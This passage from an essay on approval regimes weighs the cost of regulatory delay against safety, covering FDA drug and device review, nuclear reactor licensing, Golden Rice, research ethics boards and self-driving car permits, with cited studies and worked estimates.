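Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, checked that the deadlines had changed when the FDA made decisions. For priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the act showed no such peak. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new serious warning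 and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and his colleagues suspect that reviewers ran out of time to settle the wording of warnings and plan how doctors should manage the risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, at least one of them an FDA economist, disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. When they corrected what they considered clear errors in the data and added factors that the 2012 study had left out, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

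Even if Carpenter is right, the finding doesn't show that fast reviews are dangerous. A drug approved in the tenth month has had a longer review than one approved in the seventh, so if speed were the problem, we would expect the drugs approved earliest to do worst. Reviewers might also approve the clear cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, in which case the doubtful drugs would have had more problems however long the review took. If rushing to meet the deadline did cause harm, the remedy is a more flexible deadline. Congress moved slightly in this direction in 2012, when it agreed to start the review clock for new drugs only after the FDA's initial 60-day check of the application.

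The fees may also have changed the pressures on staff that Schmidt described in 1974. In 2018 the news organisation ProPublica reported that companies were paying 75 per cent of the FDA's budget for scientific review, up from 27 per cent in 1993. A former FDA employee told its reporters, "Nobody gets congratulated for turning a drug down, but you get seriously questioned". The share of applications that the drug centre refused fell from a peak of 59.2 per cent in 2010 to 19.7 per cent in 2017. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether staff had become too willing to approve, staff had been too strict before, or companies had learned to submit better applications.

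### Approval on indirect evidence

User fees were meant to shorten the review of a finished application. Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in the same year, shortens the trials by letting a company get approval with indirect evidence that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company leaves proof of that benefit to a later trial. For cancer drugs, the indirect evidence is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

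The evidence behind a faster approval can be thin, as it was for Folotyn, a treatment for a rare blood cancer. In its trial, tumours shrank in 29 of 107 patients, and the improvement lasted more than 14 weeks in only 13 of them. Everyone took the drug, so the trial could not compare it with other treatments. Serious side effects occurred in 44 per cent of patients. The FDA approved Folotyn in 2009, while European regulators refused it. In 2023 the FDA's advisers heard that the trial meant to confirm its benefit would not finish until about 2030.

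In the best study of the overall record, published in *JAMA* in 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. For 46 of these, more than five years had passed since approval, and confirmatory trials had shown that 20 (43 per cent) helped patients live longer or better. Of the 46, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, firms or the agency had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

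So the FDA made more approvals permanent than had shown a benefit that patients would notice. Of the 129 approvals, 48 were made permanent, and Liu and his colleagues looked at the evidence behind each of them.

| Evidence for regular approval | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 19 |
| Patients went longer before the cancer grew or they died | 21 |
| Tumours shrank | 7 |
| Confirmatory trial was negative | 1 |

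Delaying a cancer's growth can be worthwhile, but it doesn't always lengthen patients' lives. For more than half of these drugs, the FDA had replaced evidence from one indirect measure with evidence from another, or with more evidence from the same one.

The 43 per cent is a minimum, so the programme doesn't necessarily fail more than half the time. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once it's on sale, which can hide a real gain in survival. And by the simple rule in the previous section, a 43 per cent chance of success is enough to justify approval if a drug that doesn't work does less than three quarters as much harm as a working one does good. That may well be true for a cancer with no other treatment, but it may not be for a cancer with a good existing treatment, because patients may give that treatment up.

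The rule also assumes that good and bad drugs are on sale unconfirmed for equally long. At the start of the period, the median time was 1.6 years before conversion to regular approval and 9.9 years before withdrawal, so patients were exposed to bad drugs for far longer than they had early access to good ones. By the end of the period, both times were 3.6 years. Faster withdrawals therefore greatly improved the trade-off without any change in the evidence needed for approval.

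Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, was one of the slowest drugs to be withdrawn. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found almost no difference, with 11.0 per cent of those on the drug and 11.5 per cent of those on a placebo giving birth before 35 weeks. The company fought the withdrawal until 2023. In December 2022 Congress simplified the withdrawal procedure and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. The agency first used the simpler procedure on Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug that it approved in February 2021 and withdrew in February 2024. In the confirmatory trial, patients on Pepaxto had a median survival of 19.8 months, against 25.0 months on the comparison drug.

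Companies have an obvious reason to run confirmatory trials slowly, since they can already sell the drug. Eteplirsen, the drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that Janet Woodcock, a senior official, approved over her reviewers' objections, raises levels of the protein that patients lack by less than families had hoped. According to ProPublica, Woodcock had also worried that its maker, Sarepta, might go under if she refused the drug. She defended considering this by saying that companies will never develop drugs they can't make a profit on. This deterrence argument has some force for rare diseases. But in November 2025, nine years after the approval, Sarepta reported that its confirmatory trial of two sister drugs had missed its main goal. Approval had kept the company in business but had not produced good evidence that its approach worked.

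### Closer advice for promising drugs

Since 2012, companies have been able to ask the FDA for a "breakthrough therapy" designation when early trials suggest that a drug is a large improvement over existing treatments. If the FDA grants it, senior staff advise the company closely on how to design the remaining trials. One official said the label was for "knock your socks off" treatments, but ProPublica reported that 28 per cent of the new drugs approved from 2014 to 2016 had it.

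Amitabh Chandra, Jennifer Kao, Kathleen Miller and Ariel Stern found that the FDA's breakthrough therapy designation shortened the later stages of clinical development by 23 per cent, with no sign that the drugs were less safe afterwards. Any time saved through better FDA advice would have almost no downside, since companies would waste less time on badly designed trials. But some of the gain may reflect which drugs were chosen, because the FDA gives the designation to drugs with strong early results, and a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial anyway. The researchers compared designated drugs with others to allow for this, though no comparison can remove the problem completely. The safety evidence is also limited, because there were few designated drugs and serious side effects are rare.

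Critics of faster approval usually cite Nuplazid, which Acadia developed for the hallucinations that some people with Parkinson's disease suffer. The drug failed to beat a placebo in one trial, and Acadia stopped another early. The FDA agreed to a new scale for measuring the benefit, gave the drug breakthrough status and accepted a single successful trial of 199 patients. The agency's medical reviewer calculated that if doctors treated 91 patients, seven would get the full benefit and five would suffer a serious adverse event, including one death. He recommended refusal. Ten members of the public with ties to Acadia, or to organisations it funded, spoke at a hearing, and the advisers voted 12 to 2 in favour. The FDA approved the drug in 2016.

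By March 2018 the FDA had received reports of 887 deaths among people taking the drug. Most were old and had advanced Parkinson's, so many would have died anyway, and that September the FDA said it had found no new or unexpected risk. The reviewer's figures are a better reason for doubt, because they came from trials with a comparison group. Whether freeing seven people of hallucinations justifies one death is a judgement about how bad the hallucinations are, and there was no approved alternative.

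### Lighter rules for familiar devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new Class III device, such as a heart valve, generally needs its own clinical evidence. The manufacturer of a Class II device usually only has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, and most Class I devices need no review. The agency sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lighter class, and researchers can then compare that type with those that were not moved, much as they would in an experiment.

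The economist Parker Rogers compared the two groups in *Regulating the Innovators*. After a move, companies invented more devices of the affected type, and the inventions were better on his measures of patent quality. New firms entered, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they went down.

Rogers suggests that lawsuits explain the fall. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2008, patients have largely been unable to sue in state courts over the design of a Class III device that the FDA has approved. Once a device moves to a less strictly regulated class, its maker loses this protection and has more reason to be careful. If this explanation is right, companies can do without an FDA review when somebody else will punish them for harm, but it doesn't follow that they can do without a review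 when nobody will.

The FDA moves a type of device to a lower risk class when it has years of experience with it and thinks the risk is manageable. Rogers's results are therefore evidence that the agency had waited too long with those types, but not much evidence about new ones. The FDA cleared DePuy's metal hip implant through the lighter route because it resembled earlier implants. The company recalled it in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one, because it was failing much more often than other hip implants.

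### Generic drugs and the Covid vaccines

Generic drugs are probably the clearest success. Until 1984 the maker of a copy often had to repeat the original company's trials, even though doctors had used the drug for years. These trials cost money and added almost nothing to what regulators knew. Congress then allowed makers to show only that the copy was chemically the same and reached the bloodstream in the same way. Danzon and Keuffel report that generics rose from 19 per cent of American prescriptions in 1984 to 80 per cent in 2011, when they accounted for only 27 per cent of spending on drugs.

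*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) studied a later change and found that after Congress renewed the user fees for generic drug companies in 2017 and reduced barriers to entry, more companies entered and prices fell. Cheaper generics make inventing drugs less rewarding. Casey Mulligan, an economist who had worked in the White House under President Trump, estimated that loss too, but concluded that patients gained more from competition. The fall in prices was observed, while the loss of future drugs was estimated with his model, so the net gain is less certain than the fall in prices.

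His other case was the Covid-19 vaccines. He estimated that their accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits, because the vaccines saved lives and changed the course of the economy. But approval still took time, and he estimated that half a year's delay cost the United States alone about a trillion dollars, according to a summary of his work published by the Becker Friedman Institute.

The dates show how much of that anyone could have saved. Pfizer began its large trial on 27 July 2020, announced the results on 9 November and applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November. The FDA granted it on 11 December. Authorising the vaccine half a year earlier would have meant acting in June, before the trial started, when nobody knew whether the vaccine worked. Alternatively, the agency could have accepted a different test, such as deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, though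 scientists would first have had to prepare a safe dose of the virus.

The three weeks of review are easier to criticise. At Mulligan's rate of about $5.5 billion a day, they cost roughly $115 billion. That figure assumes the doses were ready and hospitals could have given them, but by 30 December fewer than three million Americans had received one. In October the FDA had insisted on two months of safety data for at least half the volunteers, which pushed Pfizer's application back into late November, but that wait produced evidence, so it doesn't count as delay.

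The emergency authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines is the strongest case I know of for approving something early on good but incomplete evidence. Pfizer's vaccine did not get full approval until 23 August 2021, by which time about 170 million Americans had been fully vaccinated. Waiting would have left them unprotected through a winter in which thousands of people were dying every day. Doctors also noticed rare harms quickly. In April 2021 the government paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million recipients.

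Mulligan adds that people waiting for a medicine turn to substitutes that the FDA doesn't control, which may be useless or dangerous, and often use them heavily until something better is approved. Peltzman's critics had mostly missed this. If a substitute is worse than no treatment, delaying the drug does more harm than its advantage over a placebo would suggest.

Doctors could prescribe hydroxychloroquine for Covid because the FDA had already approved it for malaria, and many did. But the agency also authorised it for hospital patients with Covid in March 2020, on very weak evidence, and revoked the authorisation in June. A British trial then found that 27 per cent of patients given the drug died within four weeks, compared with 25 per cent of those given usual care. The hurried authorisation had encouraged the use of a bad substitute. People also didn't always give up substitutes when something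 better arrived. American pharmacies filled about 88,000 prescriptions a week for ivermectin, a drug for parasites, in August 2021, when vaccines were free and plentiful.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

Makary and Prasad wanted to make approval faster still. Two new routes go further than their move to one main trial.

In June 2025 Makary announced national priority vouchers, which promise a decision within one to two months. A company can qualify because its drug meets a serious medical need, or because it will make the drug in the United States or lower the price. Domestic manufacturing and lower prices may be good policies, but they don't make a drug easier to judge in eight weeks. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had put off some of these decisions because reviewers had concerns about safety or effectiveness. One of the drugs was bitopertin, for a rare disease that makes sunlight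 painful. In February the agency refused to approve it, despite the promise of a fast decision, because it wasn't convinced that lowering a chemical in patients' blood would let them spend longer in the sun. It asked for the results of a larger trial.

In November 2025, Prasad and Makary described a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments designed for one patient or a handful. Earlier that year, doctors in Philadelphia had treated a baby with a gene-editing drug made to correct his mutation. No one can run a controlled trial on a single baby, so a company that succeeds with several patients in a row could apply for approval on that record. If the children would otherwise die, the approval bar should be very low, and a run of survivors is strong evidence. For a disease that progresses slowly or unpredictably, a few good outcomes could easily be luck.

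Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys shows the risks of faster approval. Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and gene therapies, approved it for young boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy in 2023, over his reviewers' objections. In 2024 he extended it to older patients, including those who could no longer walk, although the main trial had missed its goal. In 2025 two teenagers who couldn't walk died of liver failure after taking it. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments in July, then allowed them to resume ten days later for boys who could still walk. Prasad, who had succeeded Marks, came under attack from families and some of the president's supporters, resigned, and returned within two weeks. Schmidt had complained that nobody ever held a hearing about a refusal, but by 2025 a refusal could put an official's job at risk.

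The same officials also surprised companies by being strict. In September 2025 uniQure reported that its gene therapy had slowed the decline of people with Huntington's disease by 75 per cent over three years. Only 12 patients on the high dose had been followed for that long, and the company had compared them with records of untreated patients outside the trial. uniQure said the FDA had agreed to this comparison, but in November it announced that the agency no longer accepted it. In February 2026 the FDA declined to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, which the company had tested in about 40,000 people, because the comparison group had received a standard vaccine rather than the stronger one recommended for people over 65. It reversed that decision about a week later.

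There is a reasonable case for each of these objections. The flu vaccine objection concerns the next-best alternative, which earlier approvals had often ignored. But a company that learns of an objection only after it has paid for the trial can't do much about it. Investors who see this happen will be slower to fund the next trial, so unpredictable strictness can deter companies from developing good drugs even when standards are falling on average.

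The public can now see more of the FDA's reasoning. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 of its complete response letters, which explain why it declined to approve a product. These were for products that it later approved. In September it added letters for products that it had not approved, and promised to release new ones soon after sending them. Until then the public had mostly relied on the companies' own accounts. In a study published in 2015, FDA staff checked 61 refusals and found that companies had issued no press release about 11 of them, and that 13 of the press releases gave none of the agency's reasons.

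## Nuclear power, modified crops, research ethics review and self-driving cars

Economists have studied drug approval more than any other licensing regime, but drugs have features that other proposals lack. A company applies for approval, people who are already ill bear most of the loss if the FDA refuses, and trials measure what the drug does before the agency decides. Reactors, modified crops, research protocols and self-driving cars each differ in at least one of these respects, and researchers have tried to estimate the losses from strict approval standards for all four.

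### Nuclear power

An American company needs one licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and another to run it, or a combined licence for both. If the NRC refuses, people still want electricity, so the loss depends on which power stations run instead.

Nobody can observe the output of a reactor that was never built, but the German government closed working reactors whose output was known. When the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in March 2011, Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. The government shut eight within months and two more by 2017. Withdrawing permission is different from refusing it, but in both cases other power stations have to supply the electricity.

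The effect of Germany's reactor closures should be measured against what would have happened in the same years with the reactors still running. Between 2010 and 2017 Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52 to 112 gigawatts, coal stations produced about as much as before, and net exports of electricity rose. Wind and solar power therefore seem to have replaced the lost nuclear output, but had the reactors stayed open, the new wind and solar farms could have replaced coal.

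Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained an algorithm on hourly records of German power stations, along with electricity demand, fuel prices and the weather. They used it to predict how much each station would have produced in each hour with and without the closed reactors. They estimated that coal stations and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

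They next estimated how much extra pollution people near the coal stations had breathed and how many of them it had killed. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported the result that became famous. Of the phaseout's total cost of $12.2 billion a year, $8.7 billion came from the pollution, or about $7.9 million per death.

The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis and co-authors, 2022), lowered the estimated cost to €3–8 billion a year, roughly a quarter to three quarters of the working paper's figure. If the estimated deaths fell in proportion, there would have been about 300 to 800 a year instead of the working paper's 1,100.

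The main objection is that the closures also removed the risk of an accident like Fukushima in Germany. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of that accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly €180 billion. If closing ten reactors cost €3 billion a year, avoiding that risk would have justified the cost only if those reactors would otherwise have had an accident on that scale at least once every 600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that large, or one every 7,500. So the German reactors would have had to be about 12 times as dangerous as the average, or an accident in crowded Germany 12 times as expensive as Fukushima. If the closures cost €8 billion a year, the multiple is above 30. Jarvis and his co-authors also concluded that the closures cost more than they were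 worth, and only an extreme view of accident costs would reverse that.

In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported closing the country's nuclear plants. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, attributes this support partly to the problem Kazman saw with drugs: Germans remember the fear after Chernobyl, but doctors can rarely trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

The substitute can also do harm by costing more. After Fukushima, Japan closed its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people in large cities then used less electricity and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014.

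In the May 2025 executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump accused the NRC of guarding Americans against the most remote risks while ignoring the pollution from alternative sources of energy. He also complained that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it earns more from slow reviews. He told it to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an old one running. If the NRC takes longer, it can't charge for the extra hours.

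It isn't clear how much harm the NRC's slowness has done. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 new reactors, but power companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those came into service in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original budget. Companies dropped most of the other projects because they expected to lose money, partly because natural gas had become cheap, so faster licensing alone would not have got the other 12 built. Regulation may still have contributed, since demanding design changes during construction makes building slower and more expensive. Trump told the NRC to make such demands harder to justify.

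The order gave the NRC until late November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. By May it had completed five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). It had also issued a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium plant and renewed the Robinson plant's licence in less than 12 months. In July it proposed the 553-page rule that Patel describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). On 3 November it published a final rule on hearings, in which members of the public can challenge a licence. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects even the most complex hearings to finish within 11 to 13.5 months. A week later, according to Keith's *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (2026), the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish hearings on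 certain applications when nobody asks for one.

Another new rule lets applicants reuse data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. Critics feared that the NRC would stop doing its own checks, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, and the NRC added wording stating that its safety standards would not change. The loss of staff may matter more. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". An inexperienced reviewer who runs out of time can approve a reactor without checking it properly or refuse a safe one, and a deadline does not make the right decision more likely.

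### Genetically modified crops

Most governments require a permit before farmers can plant a genetically modified crop, and many require a separate one before people can eat it. The argument about delay centres on Golden Rice, which scientists altered to produce beta-carotene in the grain. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. Children who lack the vitamin can go blind and are more likely to die of infections such as measles.

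Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India's delay in approving Golden Rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life. They treated the government as an investor who can act now or wait. Because approval is hard to undo and waiting may bring new information, a sensible government would approve a crop only when the expected benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated the benefits and found that, to justify waiting for a decade, the government must have thought the costs were at least $199 million a year.

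Wesseler and Zilberman inferred the $199 million from the delay, assuming that the government had weighed costs against benefits. They didn't measure any harm from the rice. If officials were simply avoiding a political fight, the figure shows how much avoiding it was worth to them, which is why the paper's title refers to the power of the opposition.

The estimate of 1.4 million life years depends on how many deaths more vitamin A would prevent. It amounts to 140,000 a year, about 6 per cent of the 2.3 million that Alexander Stein and colleagues had attributed to vitamin A deficiency in India each year, so Wesseler and Zilberman didn't assume that Golden Rice would solve the whole problem. Most of those 2.3 million came from deaths of young children. Earlier trials had found that vitamin A capsules cut child deaths by nearly a quarter, but a trial of a million children in northern India,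 published in 2013, found a reduction of about 4 per cent, which could be due to chance. If the later result is nearer the truth for India, the estimate could be several times too high.

A more basic dispute is whether there was a finished crop to approve. Wesseler and Zilberman describe Golden Rice as available since early 2000. The version published that year contained only 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram of grain, and a version with up to 37 micrograms followed in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led the work, said its candidate had yielded less in field trials than comparable local varieties, and it later switched to another. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project, argued in 2016 that critics had blamed activists for what was mostly a breeding problem.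 Nobody applied anywhere for permission to sell or plant the rice commercially until about 2016.

Regulation may still be partly to blame. A permit covers only one insertion of the new genes, at one place in the plant's DNA, and each insertion needs its own expensive studies. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, has long argued that this forced the team to work under heavy restrictions from the start. Supporters also say that it made the team commit to a single insertion before they knew how it would perform in the field. If so, regulation contributed to the poor yields, even though regulators never refused anything. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied to their critics that misguided regulations had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years, and they did not withdraw the earlier estimate.

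The clearest delay is in Bangladesh, where researchers applied for approval in November 2017 and were still waiting years later. The loss counted from that date is much smaller than the loss counted from 2000, but the regulator is responsible for nearly all of the smaller loss.

The Philippines came closest to using the crop. Its regulators declared Golden Rice safe to eat in December 2019 and allowed commercial planting in July 2021, and farmers harvested about 70 tonnes the next year. Opponents, including the farmers' network MASIPAG and Greenpeace, sued. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine, until government agencies could show that the crops were safe and properly monitored. The judges applied the precautionary principle, under which doubt about whether an activity will do serious harm is a reason to stop it.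 The government's lawyers had no similar principle to invoke about the harm of going without the rice.

It is uncertain how much the ruling harmed Filipino children, because vitamin A deficiency had become less common while scientists were developing Golden Rice. The share of young children with the deficiency fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 15 per cent in 2008, while the government was handing out vitamin A capsules. People might also have been slow to buy the rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a Philippine study that linked acceptance to communication and to how easily consumers thought they could buy the rice.

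The court case has not stopped the regulators from approving other modified rice. In June 2026 Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reported that they had cleared HIZ039, which its developers intend to provide 30 to 50 per cent of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant women need. MASIPAG wants the government to suspend HIZ039. It says the court cases exposed flaws in the 2021 rules, which the regulators kept using. Developers of new crops now risk losing a permit after the first harvest.

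### Research ethics review

An ethics committee, known as an institutional review board, usually has to approve the study protocol and consent form before researchers at an American university can enrol volunteers. The board judges a written plan before anyone has carried it out, so it has no results from the study to go by. Of the regimes covered here, this is the most similar to reviewing a plan written by an AI.

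Simon Whitney, a doctor, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, proposed a way to estimate the deaths that this review causes in a 2011 article in the *Journal of Internal Medicine*. It starts with a trial that showed that some treatment saves lives:

lives lost = lives the treatment saves each year × years that review added to the trial

The ISIS-2 trial shows how many people can die when a trial is delayed. Between 1985 and 1987 doctors in 16 countries gave 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks aspirin, streptokinase, both or neither. Within five weeks, 9.4 per cent of those on aspirin had died of heart attacks or other vascular causes, against 11.8 per cent of those on a placebo. If the trial led doctors to give aspirin to an extra half of the 700,000 heart attack patients that American hospitals admitted each year, it would save 8,400 lives a year in the United States alone. Delaying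 the trial by six months would then mean 4,200 more deaths.

The arithmetic is simple, but the length of the delay is hard to establish. The organisers of ISIS-2 believed that American rules, which required long written consent forms from people having a heart attack, had slowed recruitment and cost thousands of lives. British doctors could explain the trial more briefly. But nobody knows how many patients American hospitals would have recruited under British rules, so the delay can only be estimated. Some waiting also does no harm, since researchers may use the time to hire staff and arrange supplies of the drug.

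Choosing ISIS-2 as the example also makes review look worse than it is, because most trials don't find a treatment that saves thousands of lives. If one large trial in ten did, delaying a typical trial by a month would lead to about 70 deaths, not 700. A fair count would also include trials that expose a harmful treatment. In 1989 the CAST trial found that two drugs doctors had been giving to heart attack survivors to steady their heartbeat more than doubled their risk of death. Delaying CAST would have led to deaths, just as delaying ISIS-2 would. Patients lose by waiting for a drug's approval only if the drug is good, but they can lose by waiting for a trial whichever way it comes out, because doctors go on using the worse treatment until they learn the result.

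Ethics boards exist because researchers working without them mistreated their subjects. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed 399 black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them or telling them what they had, and continued after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. In 1963 doctors in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 studies by respected researchers that had put people at risk, most without their proper consent. After a newspaper exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which required review boards.

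The Tuskegee study had hundreds of direct victims, but it may have harmed many more people. In a 2018 paper, the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker found that after the study was exposed, black men who lived closer to Tuskegee became more distrustful of doctors and used hospitals less. They estimated that the life expectancy of black men at age 45 fell by up to a year and a half as a result. If they are right, most of the people harmed cannot be individually identified, like the victims of Vioxx.

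Review doesn't always stop such studies. In 1969 a government panel made up mostly of doctors considered whether to end the Tuskegee study and recommended continuing it.

Because boards at different hospitals often review the same protocol, researchers can see how much the verdict depends on the reviewer. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described submitting one study for review at 43 sites. The study examined how clinics for veterans followed medical guidelines and involved no experimental treatment. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required the full process and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. At most one of these judgments of the risk can have been right, and the rejection was almost certainly a mistake.

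Officials have reason to be strict about even low-risk studies. Peter Pronovost and colleagues asked intensive care units in Michigan to follow a short checklist when inserting tubes into large veins, and bloodstream infections fell by about two thirds. In 2007, after a complaint, the federal office that oversees ethics boards decided that the project was human research and should have gone through full review, and the team stopped collecting data. The office changed its position in early 2008 after doctors protested. Unlike in most cases, the people who stood to lose from a refusal could point to the results, because the researchers already had them.

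Regulators have since removed some of the duplication. Since January 2020, American institutions taking part in the same federally funded study have generally had to rely on a single board. This saves time, but it also removes the chance to see how much boards disagree about the same protocol, as 43 boards once did. Since January 2024, the FDA has let boards waive consent for some trials that carry minimal risk, but ISIS-2 would not have qualified. In Britain, new rules that took effect on 28 April 2026 combine the drug regulator's review of a trial with the ethics review and set time limits for both.

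### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is an AI system that needs permission to operate. In the United States, no federal agency approves new models before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall afterwards. Approval is left to the states. California, for example, requires one permit to test cars without a driver and further permits to carry paying passengers.

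In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research organisation, compared policies on when to let self-driving cars on the road. The loosest policy lets the public use the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, while the stricter ones require them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer. They calculated American road deaths over the following decades under different assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. In almost every case the loosest policy saved the most lives, often hundreds of thousands more than the stricter ones.

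A simplified version with invented figures shows where such a large gap comes from. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads. Once governments allow self-driving cars, the cars take over another 5 per cent of all driving each year until they do all of it. If they launch early, they start 10 per cent safer than human drivers and become 90 per cent safer after 20 years on the road. If they launch late, after 15 years of testing, they are 90 per cent safer from the start.

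| Lives saved in total after | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7,400 | 0 |
| 15 years | 123,200 | 0 |
| 30 years | 631,600 | 216,000 |

Most of the 415,600 extra lives are saved long after the launch, because an early start gives people more time to switch. The cars' safety on the first day hardly matters. If they began 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers and improved slightly faster, so that they were still 90 per cent safer than human drivers after 20 years, the early launch would cause about 100 extra deaths in its first year but save 605,000 lives over 30 years. The example therefore justifies releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, as long as they improve on the road.

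The result depends on that last condition. If the early cars stayed only 10 per cent safer, the early launch would save 82,000 lives over 30 years and the late one 216,000. A backlash would also change the result. If a terrible crash in the fifth year led governments to ban the cars until year 20, when they returned 90 per cent safer, the early launch would save only about 106,000 lives. People who favour waiting are mostly worried about one of these two cases, and the invented figures can't show how likely either is.

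A regulator also has to know that a car is 10 per cent safer, which is hard to establish. Americans have about one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. In 2016 Kalra and her colleague Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night would need about 12 years to drive that far. A regulator who requires proof about deaths before launch is in practice refusing permission, because companies can only cover that distance by launching.

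Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so evidence about them comes sooner. By September 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven 127 million miles in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reported that they had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. At average American rates, human drivers would have had one or two fatal crashes in that distance, so the record is still weak evidence about deaths.

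Little of the evidence is fully independent. The insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles, compared with 26 expected for human drivers, but Waymo staff co-wrote the study. Companies must report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check how many there were, but they still rely on Waymo for the number of miles. The results also cover only one company's cars, in cities it chose. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus gains less safety than one who would have driven, because buses are safer than cars.

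Self-driving cars with a good average safety record can still make mistakes that most human drivers know to avoid. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children off. One such mistake doesn't prove that the cars are dangerous overall, but a reviewer would be right to want it fixed before the company adds thousands of cars, since they all run the same software.

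A regulator has no safe way to approve a company whose reports it can't trust, as happened with Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding the footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted sending federal officials a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The crash itself might have led only to a software fix if regulators had still been able to rely on what Cruise told them.

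In the United States, a company that wants to sell cars without a steering wheel or pedals generally needs an exemption from federal standards, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Members of Congress have proposed raising that limit since 2017. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a formal notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than RAND's threshold of 10 per cent better than average, because the average includes drunk drivers, who are involved in about 30 per cent of American road deaths. The British government planned small trials from spring 2026 and expects the full system to begin in the second half of 2027.

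### What these cases add to the case of drugs

Harmful substitutes such as hydroxychloroquine are the exception with drugs. When Germany closed nuclear plants, however, the substitute caused most of the loss, because pollution from the coal stations that ran instead killed people. Even a careful regulator will miss this harm if it looks only at the applicant's risks.

The hardest question about Golden Rice is who was responsible for its delay. Drug companies submit dated applications, so outsiders can at least measure how long the review took. Breeders, activists, regulators and judges all slowed the rice, and an estimate that starts in 2000 counts time the breeders spent on their work as delay caused by regulators and judges.

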